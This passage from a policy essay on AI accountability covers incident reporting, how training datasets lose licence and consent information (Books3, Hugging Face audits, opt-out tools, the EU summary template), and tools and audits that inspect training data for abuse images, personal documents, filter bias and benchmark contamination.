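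Privacy is still a serious objection, because someone has to read a few conversations to check the labels. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action over outside companies' review of private chats. Asking for consent would address much of this objection. A company could ask a random sample of users whether auditors may read their chats, then publish the refusal rate so that readers could judge how biased the sample might be.

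Fear of liability discourages companies from reporting incidents, as well as from publishing test results. The states now quote OpenAI's admissions against the company. Keeping reports of near misses confidential would reduce this fear with little harm to the public, because nobody was hurt. Confidentiality for reports of deaths would be much harder to defend, because bereaved families might lose evidence they need.

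Over-reporting is the easiest objection to meet. If OpenAI filed a separate report on just 1% of the 560,000 users in its estimate, a regulator would receive 5,600 reports about one product and would probably read few of them closely. Companies should report deaths and hospital admissions individually, and all more common incidents as quarterly totals with the number of users, their age groups and the detector's error rate.

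## Permission and origin: what training-data tools do not record

Developers choose training data long before people use the model and report incidents. It is hard to find out later where each item came from and whether its maker agreed to its use for training.

### Where developers find data

Most pre-training text comes from the web. A developer can run its own crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages, or download the archive of the non-profit Common Crawl. Popular collections such as C4, RedPajama and Dolma consist largely of filtered Common Crawl pages. For post-training data, developers often search a catalogue. The largest is Hugging Face's, and many of its entries are bundles of other people's datasets. The Flan Collection, for example, contains 450 datasets.

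Developers also buy licences from publishers and archives, and they generate synthetic data by having one model write training examples for another. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models. Longpre and colleagues point out that makers of synthetic datasets don't always pass on such restrictions. It is also uncertain whether the restrictions bind someone who downloads the dataset later.

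### A novel repackaged twice

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how someone packaged 196,640 books from the pirate library Bibliotik as a dataset called Books3. The dataset circulated under the MIT licence, a software licence that allows almost any use. The research group EleutherAI then included Books3 in the Pile, a collection of 22 datasets.

| Stage | Licence on record | Author's consent | Terms of use |
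|---|---|---|---|
| E-book in a shop | None; all rights reserved | To the sale | Usually a ban on copying |
| Books3 | MIT | No record | No record |
| The Pile | None declared | No record | No record |
| A model trained on the Pile | Whatever the developer chooses | No record | The developer's own |

A developer who checked only the Books3 label would have found a permission that none of the books' rights holders had given. A Danish rights holders' group got Books3 taken down in 2023, but developers had already trained models on it. In a case against Anthropic, a US court held that training on books was fair use, a defence under American copyright law, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

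Information about permissions can also be lost without any piracy. The small language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 1,656 applications on GitHub use, has the permissive Apache licence. An application developer who checks only that licence would not learn that nine of the model's 21 declared training datasets have no declared licence, or that three have "share-alike" terms, which require adaptations to keep the same licence.

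### Tracing licences by hand

The main evidence on this problem comes from *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which covers 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular post-training collections. Annotators gathered every licence listed for each dataset on GitHub, Hugging Face and other sites, then looked for one that the dataset's makers had applied to the data itself. They recorded whether that licence allowed commercial use, required credit or had share-alike terms. Where a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest.

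The team then compared its findings with Hugging Face's labels, using four categories: commercial use allowed, non-commercial, academic only and unspecified. The labels matched for 35% of the datasets. The Cheatsheet's figure that 65% of Hugging Face dataset licences are missing or wrong comes from this comparison.

| Result of the comparison | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 655 | 35% |
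| Hugging Face had no licence; the annotators found one | 894 | 48% |
| Hugging Face had a licence; the annotators found none for the data | 175 | 9% |
| Both had a licence, in different categories | 134 | 7% |

Most of the 65% therefore reflects missing information. In 122 datasets, or under 7%, the label wrongly allowed commercial use of restricted data, often because uploaders had applied the licence for a project's code to its data. Even within the 35%, neither side had a licence in 395 of the 655 cases.

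The figure covers a selection of popular text datasets in 2023, not everything on Hugging Face. The annotators recorded the licences that dataset makers chose but did not establish whether the makers had the right to grant them. A collection of forum posts could pass this audit with a clear licence even if nobody had asked their writers for permission.

The Initiative's later paper, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), deals more directly with that problem. It covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. YouTube had become a major source, and someone who adds a video to a dataset can leave out its terms, as happened with the novels in Books3.

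*Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined 14,000 web domains used in training collections. In about a year, website owners had fully blocked AI crawlers from at least 5% of the text in C4, and at least 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. Many site owners had evidently objected in these terms, which crawlers don't read.

### What newer audits found

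Jewitt and his co-workers have since followed licences from datasets to models to applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application removed restrictive terms. *Don't Trust the Label* traced 232,270 chains, each with one dataset, one model and one application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where all three had one, permissive licences lasted from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, but each restrictive category lasted less than 7% of the time.

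Counting chains gives popular models and datasets enormous weight. MiniLM alone, with 21 datasets and 1,656 applications, could produce almost 35,000 chains, or 15% of the total. The 62.3% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of datasets that lack a licence. The top 10% of unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases where a model with a definite licence was trained on data without one, so settling the licence status of ImageNet, the Pile and a few others would help thousands of applications.

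A changed licence label also doesn't prove a breach. Wikipedia's text has share-alike terms, and only 86 of the 4,849 chains that start from a Wikipedia dataset keep both of its licence categories. But we can't tell from the labels whether a trained model legally counts as an adaptation of its training text. The step from model to application is clearer, because an application that includes a model redistributes or runs the model itself, which the licence covers.

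*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5% of datasets labelled with common permissive licences lacked the full licence text, although these licences require anyone who passes on the material to include it. A missing text is a smaller fault than a false permission, because an owner who selects "MIT" from a menu has shown what they intend and can quickly add the file.

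These audits can cover only the 7.1% of Hugging Face models whose makers declare their training datasets. Few developers seem to ask about the rest. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) found one discussion about compatibility with the training data in a sample of 171 about language-model licences on Hugging Face, and none in 84 about dataset licences.

### What opt-out tools can express

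A website owner can use a file called robots.txt to list which crawlers may fetch which pages. The trade publication PPC Land reports that Anthropic's ClaudeBot reads this file before it fetches anything else. Anthropic says that the crawler obeys the file and doesn't open password-protected pages, and OpenAI says much the same of its crawler, GPTBot. But the file cannot block a crawler, so website owners have to trust the companies to obey it.

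For *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), researchers varied the robots.txt instructions on their institution's websites and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The bots obeyed strict instructions less often than lenient ones, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. Search crawlers fetch pages to answer users' questions, so their behavior doesn't show that training crawlers skip the file as often. A site's own records also can't show whether a developer got the same page from someone else.

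Other tools let people express more:

| Tool | What it can express | What happens when someone copies the work |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which crawlers may fetch which pages | The other site's file applies |
| Opt-out registry, such as Spawning's | An objection to training on listed works or sites | Copies at other addresses may need their own entries |
| Draft AI preferences from the Internet Engineering Task Force | Separate answers for uses such as training and search | The other site's preferences apply |
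| Really Simple Licensing (2025) | Licence terms, including payment | The other site's terms apply |
| A preference stored inside an image or other file | An objection to training | It stays with the file unless software removes it |

Hugging Face built Spawning's registry into its site, but Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that few creators or developers used it. A registry helps only if developers check it, and until they do, creators have little reason to register.

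The makers of The Stack v2, a large collection of computer code, let programmers withdraw their work, but copies may remain in other people's projects, under licences the programmers did not choose. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) studied files that several projects had reused. In more than 60% of cases, the dataset's record of a file's origin differed from another archive's. At least 27% of the files with the wrong origin had a different licence from the one recorded.

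Old crawls also don't reflect later opt-outs. C4 comes from a 2019 crawl, so a newspaper that blocked AI crawlers in 2024 is still in it. Developers can fix this by applying current opt-outs to older crawls, as the Swiss AI Initiative did for its Apertus models. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) measured how leaving out sites that object affects performance. Small models trained from scratch did almost as well on general knowledge, but did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine when the training data excluded major publishers. That is a good argument for respecting opt-outs in general training and paying for the specialised material.

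### Better records, open text and paid licences

Structured metadata would make origins easier to trace. Croissant, a format introduced by the industry group MLCommons in 2024, gives datasets standard machine-readable fields for details such as the creator and licence. The Data Provenance Initiative's software can produce a combined record for hundreds of datasets. Hugging Face already has a field where model makers can list their training data, so filling it in requires no new technology. Required fields would help with the 894 blanks in the 2023 audit, but wouldn't prevent false entries such as the MIT licence listed for Books3. A useful record would also include a link to the original source and the name of whoever granted permission.

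Another remedy is to train only on text that anyone may use. The *Common Pile* (2025) contains eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. It excludes sources where someone was suspected of attaching an open licence to another person's work. Two seven-billion-parameter models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar computing power. Open text was therefore enough to match good small models from 2023, but this doesn't show that it would be enough at today's frontier, where developers train on far more text.

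Licences can fill some of the gap. In 2024, HarperCollins offered authors the option of licensing their books to an AI company for $5,000 per book, split equally between author and publisher. At that price, a collection the size of Books3 would cost about $980 million, which is less than Anthropic's settlement.

The same price could not apply to the whole web. If a book has 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), it costs five cents per token, and ten trillion tokens would cost $500 billion. PPC Land argues more generally that no licensing deal can supply enough text. Most web pages would sell for far less than a book, though, and many owners would ask for nothing. Reaching millions of owners is the harder problem, and collective licensing through a body like a music royalty society may work better than separate contracts. Image generators need a smaller variety of sources,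 and Bria says it trained its Bria 3.2 model only on licensed images.

### The EU's public summary

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Providers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary.

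| Source of data | What the provider must state | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one | Licences; names of smaller ones |
| Commercially licensed data | Whether it has any, and in which media | The licensors and the works |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public; a general description of the rest | Names that aren't public |
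| Web crawling | Crawler names, behaviour and dates; the top 10% of domains by amount of content | All other domains; individual works |
| Users' data | Which services it came from | The amount |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | The amount |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data in its medium. A developer with 40 public text datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them, because each makes up only 2.5%. A ready-made collection counts as one dataset, so a developer can name it without listing its components, even if there are hundreds. Under this rule, a developer that trained on the Pile could have named it without mentioning Books3. Providers are asked on the form how they respected opt-outs, but it has no field for the licence of each dataset.

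The Commission left out individual works to protect trade secrets and because the law requires only a summary. It recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from a particular domain. A novelist whose book is on someone else's site would need to know which domain to ask about.

Many published summaries omit even what the form requires. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one dataset, Common Crawl, and doesn't give the version. OpenAI lists types of site, such as "legal and government resources", instead of the domains the form requires. It dates its crawling from about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded, so someone else must have collected the earliest pages. The summary is more useful in naming GPTBot, a crawler that site owners can block, and in disclosing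 that OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations.

When enforcement began in August 2026, researchers at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 training-data summaries, none of which listed the specific websites the provider had crawled (AI Accountability Lab, 2026, *Enforcement day is here!*). The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, and it lists another 46 models for which the lab could not find one. Those 46 include four Granite models from IBM, the company that ranked first in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

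Of the 64 summaries graded so far, 27 received a D+ or lower for usefulness. The seven A+ grades went to Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria, none of them a frontier laboratory. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the grading method, which uses 242 checks of whether each answer is clear, complete and usable. The method skips questions that don't apply, so a company that does no crawling avoids the hardest part of the form. A high grade therefore indicates a well-completed form but doesn't prove that creators consented. One of the graders, Gahntz, had helped write an earlier proposal for a more detailed template, though the missing domain lists are a matter of fact.

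Some weaknesses would remain even if every provider completed the form. Maynard notes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that Hugging Face ticks "more than 10 trillion tokens" for its three-billion-parameter SmolLM3, as do the providers of the largest commercial models. Nobody outside the companies checks the answers, and there is no official register of summaries. A register would be the cheapest improvement, and would save rights holders from having to search for the summaries themselves, which took the Dublin researchers months.

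In August 2026, the European Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted those that had published no summary, as Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, according to Mätzler. California's similar disclosure law, AB 2013, also requires only high-level summaries.

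### Do developers need records of consent?

Rights holders argue that copyright normally requires permission before copying, so developers should have to obtain it. An opt-out reverses that rule, because each author has to find and refuse every crawler. The Law Society of Ireland, in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, concludes that the EU template for training-data summaries may disappoint those who want to identify and license specific works.

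Developers reply that they often don't need permission. In the United States they rely on fair use, though courts have ruled differently on it in different cases. EU law allows text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder has reserved the right in an appropriate way. Developers also say that getting consent from every rights holder is impractical. OpenAI told a British parliamentary committee that training leading models without copyrighted material would be impossible. The Common Pile weakens that claim for small models but doesn't refute it for large ones.

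The objection about practicality is convincing for consent, since many web pages name no author and give no way to contact one. It is much weaker for origin. A crawler already has a page's address, the date and the site's opt-out instructions when it fetches the page. At 200 bytes per page, a record of these for ten billion pages would take two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk.

Developers also need such records even under their own reading of the law. The ruling against Anthropic depended on where its copies came from, even though the court accepted the training itself. In the EU, a developer can't show that it respected a reservation of rights without a record of the site's instructions on the day of the crawl. Trade secrecy is a reason to keep the full record private, but a developer could still let authors check whether a web address or passage of text was in the training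 data.

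## Contents: what tools for inspecting and filtering training data miss

Even a complete record of where the pages came from would not show what they contain. Nobody can read trillions of words, so developers and auditors inspect the collection with software and use automatic filters to delete what they don't want.

### How the inspection tools work

The simplest tools produce summary statistics. Longpre and colleagues describe one from Hugging Face that lists a dataset's most common phrases, the lengths of its entries and how its labels are distributed. These statistics can show that a dataset is full of boilerplate, but a passport number that appears once won't noticeably change any of them.

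Finding a particular phrase takes a search index. *Infini-gram* (2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in a text, sorted by the words that follow. For "the cat saw the dog run", the sorted list is:

- cat saw the dog run
- dog run
- run
- saw the dog run
- the cat saw the dog run
- the dog run

Both places where "the" occurs are now next to each other in the list. To count a phrase, the software finds the first and last entries that begin with it and counts the entries from one to the other. In a text of 1.4 trillion tokens, it can find each of those two entries by halving the list about 41 times.

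The drawback is that these indexes can be several times as large as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a compressed index 44% as large as the text, and indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine. Another tool, What's In My Big Data, covers 35 terabytes using a commercial search engine.

Image search usually works by similarity. A model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the software returns the images whose numbers are closest to those of the query. This kind of search can find an X-ray even if the caption doesn't mention one. But it returns the closest images even when none of them match, so it is a poor way to show that a dataset contains no X-rays.

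Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, went in the other direction, from a model's answer back to its training text. Their tool works in five steps:

1. Find the longest passages in the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones, judged by length and how rare their words are.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages and repeated documents.
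5. Rank the documents by relevance to the question and answer.

Searching 4.6 trillion tokens of training data for text that matches a typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds. A match is useful for checking a claim, because the user can read the original page. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. If a hundred pages contain the same sentence, the model may have learned it from any of them, or pieced it together from other pages.

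### What one query misses

In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) searched 1.4 trillion tokens of educational web text for "olympics gold medalist". Their tool also looks for phrases with similar words and scores how close each one is to the query.

| Phrase | Similarity to the query | Times found |
|---|---|---|
| olympics gold medalist | 100% | 838 |
| olympics gold medallist | 89.1% | 456 |
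| olympic gold medalist | 86.4% | 95,816 |
| olympics silver medalist | 84.8% | 500 |
| olympic gold medallist | 82.0% | 22,506 |

An exact search would have found only the first row, less than 1% of the gold medallists in this table. The looser search finds the rest, but it ranks silver medallists above gold medallists in the British spelling. A researcher who wants a reliable count still has to read the list and choose which rows to count.

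SoftMatcha 2 compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States". It would also miss a sentence such as "she came first in Tokyo", or a French translation. Code causes similar trouble because programmers often change names when they copy it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that for renamed snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did. Each new name breaks the matching passage into short pieces that many other files share.

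Text search also misses words inside pictures unless someone extracts them first. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, extracted the text from a sample of 12.8 million captioned images. Their software flagged about 370,000 possible addresses in the captions and 1.4 million inside the images. Many of the flags were wrong, but searching only the captions would have missed most of the possible addresses.

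None of these tools helps an outsider inspect a closed dataset. OLMoTrace works for the OLMo models because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all their training data.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B was a public list of about 5.8 billion links to images, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion and other popular image generators. LAION, the non-profit that made it, filtered out suspected child sexual abuse material before releasing it.

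In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the filters had missed some child sexual abuse material. Thiel compared fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material, then used similarity search and classifiers to look for more. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not view the material and that a Canadian child protection centre confirmed matches where possible. The study found hundreds of known abuse images and many new candidates, which outside parties then verified.

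LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) says it checked the links against more than 16 million fingerprints from two child protection organisations, along with others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. These include 1,008 that the Stanford study had reported as live. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead, but that bound covers only material its partners knew about by July 2024. Thiel's new candidates show that such lists are incomplete. As a precaution, LAION also removed about 65 million entries that its image and caption filters both marked as suspicious, most of which must be harmless.

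Copies are harder to clean because everyone who used the list downloaded their own images. LAION invites these users to compare their list with the new one and delete any images whose links have been removed. The comparison doesn't reveal which links were illegal, because tens of millions of harmless links were removed too. But LAION can't make anyone delete their copies, and deleting an image doesn't remove its influence from a model that has already trained on it.

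### A scan without a source

With closed datasets, outsiders depend on what the company tells them. In 2025, Amazon scanned data it had gathered for AI training and reported hundreds of thousands of suspected child sex abuse images to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) reports that Amazon removed the material before training. Amazon had set the scan to flag too much rather than too little, and says a high percentage of the flags were false. Google and OpenAI also scan their training data and have reported suspected material, but NCMEC says all the other companies together made only a handful of such reports.

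Amazon could not say where the images came from, so NCMEC could not pass on anything useful to the police. The reporting form also caused confusion because it had one box for anything to do with generative AI. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, points out that the press and lawmakers spent six months treating Amazon's 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 as evidence of a surge in AI-generated images. None of the reports concerned an AI-generated image. If Amazon had kept the web address of each file, as the record of origin proposed earlier would require, investigators could have followed up the true matches.

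### Personal documents in CommonPool

Auditors have no list of fingerprints for private documents, so they have to look for these documents in other ways. Hong and colleagues studied DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images released in 2023 as a successor to LAION-5B. *DataComp* (2023) describes the collection as "highly likely" to contain sensitive data. Its makers discarded images and captions that their filters flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable, and supplied software that blurs faces during download.

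The team downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection, used software to flag possible personal information, and checked the flagged items by eye. They found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates, some belonging to children.

They counted résumés more carefully. A search for terms such as "curriculum vitae" found 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. They matched 168 of these to real people online by at least three details, such as job title and graduation year. Multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 such résumés in the whole collection, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. Some of the résumés gave the person's disability, race or children's dates of birth.

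The team also tested the face blurring by running a second face detector on 100,000 images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the original detector had found none. The team checked these by eye and found real human faces in 854, while the others were drawings or mistakes. That is 0.85% of the sample, which would be about 109 million images in the full collection. Most of the missed faces were too small to identify easily, but some were clear, and a few appeared beside the person's full name.

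These estimates are low because the text analysis covered only English and the face count left out any face that both detectors missed. The makers' warning was honest, but "highly likely" could describe a collection with a hundred private documents or one with a hundred thousand, and a developer might reasonably use the first and refuse the second.

### How a rare language disappears

One of the first filters applied to a collection identifies the language of each page. It can fail badly for small languages even when it does well on tests. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) gives an example in which 10,000 of 100 billion web pages are in a rare language. The filter recognises 99% of the pages in that language and wrongly accepts 0.01% of all other pages. The table also includes a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of page.

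| | Test set | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the rare language | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Other pages | 10,000 | 100 billion |
| Correct matches | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| False matches | 1 | 10 million |
| Share of matches that are correct | 99.99% | 0.1% |

The same arithmetic explains why an operator's reviewers are overwhelmed by false alarms. The false matches include text in related languages, strings of emoji and badly converted PDFs.

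Real systems have done almost as badly. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) cites one with a median score of 98% on benchmark data, but when people checked the collections it produced from the web, the median share of text in the right language was 5%.

*FineWeb2* (2025) describes a partial fix. The researchers listed words that are common in each language and rare in others, then counted the pages that contained none of them. In about a third of 1,900 languages, more than 10% of pages had none of the listed words, and the researchers deleted those pages. When they checked three languages by hand, the share of correct pages had risen by almost 30% for some. The method takes little compute and is clearly worth using, but it could delete genuine pages in a dialect or spelling that the word list leaves out.

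### Filters for quality and toxicity

A quality classifier is typically trained to give higher scores to pages that resemble a chosen set of good writing, such as books or Wikipedia, so its scores depend on whose writing is in that set. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the kind of filter used for GPT-3 and applied it to US high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores were largely unrelated to whether a news source was factual.

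Toxicity filters can remove people along with insults. The makers of C4, the web collection discussed earlier, deleted every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and sexual terms. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, estimated how often this happened to different dialects:

| Dialect of the page | Share removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
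| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

Software trained on social media posts assigned the dialects, so it may have been more likely to label a page with swearing as African American English, which would exaggerate the difference. Other evidence in the study doesn't depend on dialect labels. In samples of removed pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

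A classifier that processes whole sentences should make fewer such mistakes than a word list, though it can have its own bias against dialects. Filtering also has a drawback when it works properly. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic text made models less likely to produce it but also worse at recognising it. A developer building a moderation tool might therefore keep material that the maker of a children's tutor would delete. Both should run their filters on samples from each group and publish the share removed.

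### Test questions in the training data

If a model's training data contains the questions from a benchmark, its score may reflect memory rather than ability. To detect this contamination, Xu and colleagues cut each test question into overlapping 50-character pieces and searched the training data for each piece. They labelled a question "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces appeared somewhere in the data.

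| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |

The two zeros for AIME 2024 are there because the exam had not been written when those datasets were collected. The 10% is three questions out of 30. In DCLM-baseline, 83% of the dirty questions appeared together with the correct answer in the benchmark's format.

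A model that could answer 60% of MMLU without memorisation, but had memorised the contaminated 27.7%, would score about 71%. Many developers reduce the problem by deleting matching pages before training, so these rates describe the unfiltered data and not any particular model. Developers can also report a separate score on the uncontaminated questions, although these may be harder or easier than the rest.

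Exact matching misses test questions that appear in the training data in reworded form. Yoneda and colleagues searched for near matches to 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. Exact search had flagged 338, and the looser search added 36, of which 29 were real matches. One test question gives the sum of two numbers as 25 and their difference as 11, and asks for the larger number. The training text had the same problem with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed by a solution.

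The extra 29 may be an undercount, because the tool can find only small changes such as a swapped word or number. Full paraphrases could be more common. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on reworded test questions. The usual overlap checks found nothing wrong, yet the model scored about as well as GPT-4.

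When training data is undisclosed, only the developer can directly measure its overlap with a benchmark, so outsiders have to test the model for signs of overlap. Some benchmark makers put a unique string, called a canary, in their files. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on the file. But someone who posts a single question on a forum will leave out the canary. Another method checks whether the model assigns a relatively high probability to even the least predictable words of a question. Common phrases can also get high probabilities, and *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that methods of this kind mostly did little better than guessing.

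### Kinds of data that nobody collected

Filters and searches cannot recover material that was never collected. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that open datasets favour formats that are easy to gather in bulk. Much of the speech data is people reading aloud. LibriSpeech, a standard dataset, has 960 hours of audiobooks, which lack the interruptions, mumbling and changes of mind found in conversation. Most of the 436,000 hours used to train the speech model XLS-R came from the European Parliament. A model trained on such recordings may struggle with conversation over background noise, such as two parents talking while a baby cries.

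Most images in training data come with a single caption. CommonPool has 12.8 billion of these pairs, while Multimodal C4 has only 570 million images but keeps them in their place within web pages. A repair manual needs that placement, because "turn the part shown above" means nothing without the previous picture. Realistic tasks are also scarce, because they are in companies' private logs. WildChat collected conversations from volunteers instead, but its users were unusual. Large developers can train on their own customers' conversations, so the shortage of realistic tasks is worst for universities and small firms.

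Synthetic data can fill some of these gaps cheaply. A model can write thousands of dialogues about a broken boiler, or invent résumés to replace real ones in training. Synthetic data works best where a program can check the result, as with code or arithmetic. It is much less useful for teaching a model how people speak, because the model that generates it can only imitate conversations in its own training data and, as in RealityTest, its questions tend to resemble one another. If a model writes Hausa poorly, the Hausa training data it produces will also be poor, and generating more of it won't fix that.

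Repeatedly training models on synthetic data can make this worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each model on the previous model's output and found that rare material disappeared first. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) showed that keeping the original human data alongside the new data avoids the collapse, so developers have good reason to label synthetic text and keep the human originals. Synthetic data can also bring back contamination, since the model that generates it may have memorised test questions. The rephrasing study found that a dataset written by OpenAI's models overlapped with a coding benchmark.

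### Measuring contents at release

Longpre and colleagues want makers of large datasets to publish standard measurements of what is in them. Judging by the audits, useful measurements would include the share of each language's pages that a speaker confirms are in that language, the share of each dialect that a filter removes, an estimate of the number of private documents, and contamination rates along with the matching rule used to calculate them.

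Sampling is enough for most of these. Hong and colleagues got a usable estimate of unblurred faces from 100,000 images. But sampling isn't enough for the rarest and worst material. A random 12.8 million entries from LAION-5B would have included about five of the 2,236 links that LAION removed. Makers therefore have to scan the whole collection for known abuse images, and they should publish the date of the list they scanned against so that others know when to scan again.

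Giving the public too much access to training data can do harm. A search tool that helps people find their own medical photographs also helps a stalker find someone else's. Publishing totals but letting only vetted auditors search individual items would avoid most of this risk.

A harder problem is that publishing a dataset exposes its makers to blame. Researchers could audit LAION-5B and CommonPool because their makers published them, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such audits may encourage secrecy. If only open datasets face scrutiny, developers have a reason to keep theirs closed, so the same measurements should apply to closed datasets.

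### Searching a closed dataset

The technology to let auditors search training data already exists. Yoneda and colleagues indexed 1.4 trillion tokens in 54 hours on one large rented machine, and Liu and colleagues say their tracing tool can work for any model whose provider has the full training data. A developer could keep the index on its own computers and let an auditor send queries that return only counts. This would protect most trade secrets if the number of queries were limited, since a rival with unlimited queries could work out much of the data mixture.

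The auditor would also need evidence that the index covers the data the developer used. Before training, the developer could give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset, which would reveal any later change. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal a second dataset that the developer left out, so the auditor should compare it with the training logs. The auditor should also read a random sample of the data, because a query finds only what somebody thought to search for.

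If benchmark makers keep their questions secret, searching for them on a developer's computers could reveal them. The benchmark makers could send hashes of short passages instead, but these match only identical text. Finding reworded questions would require a neutral auditor who can see both the questions and the training data.
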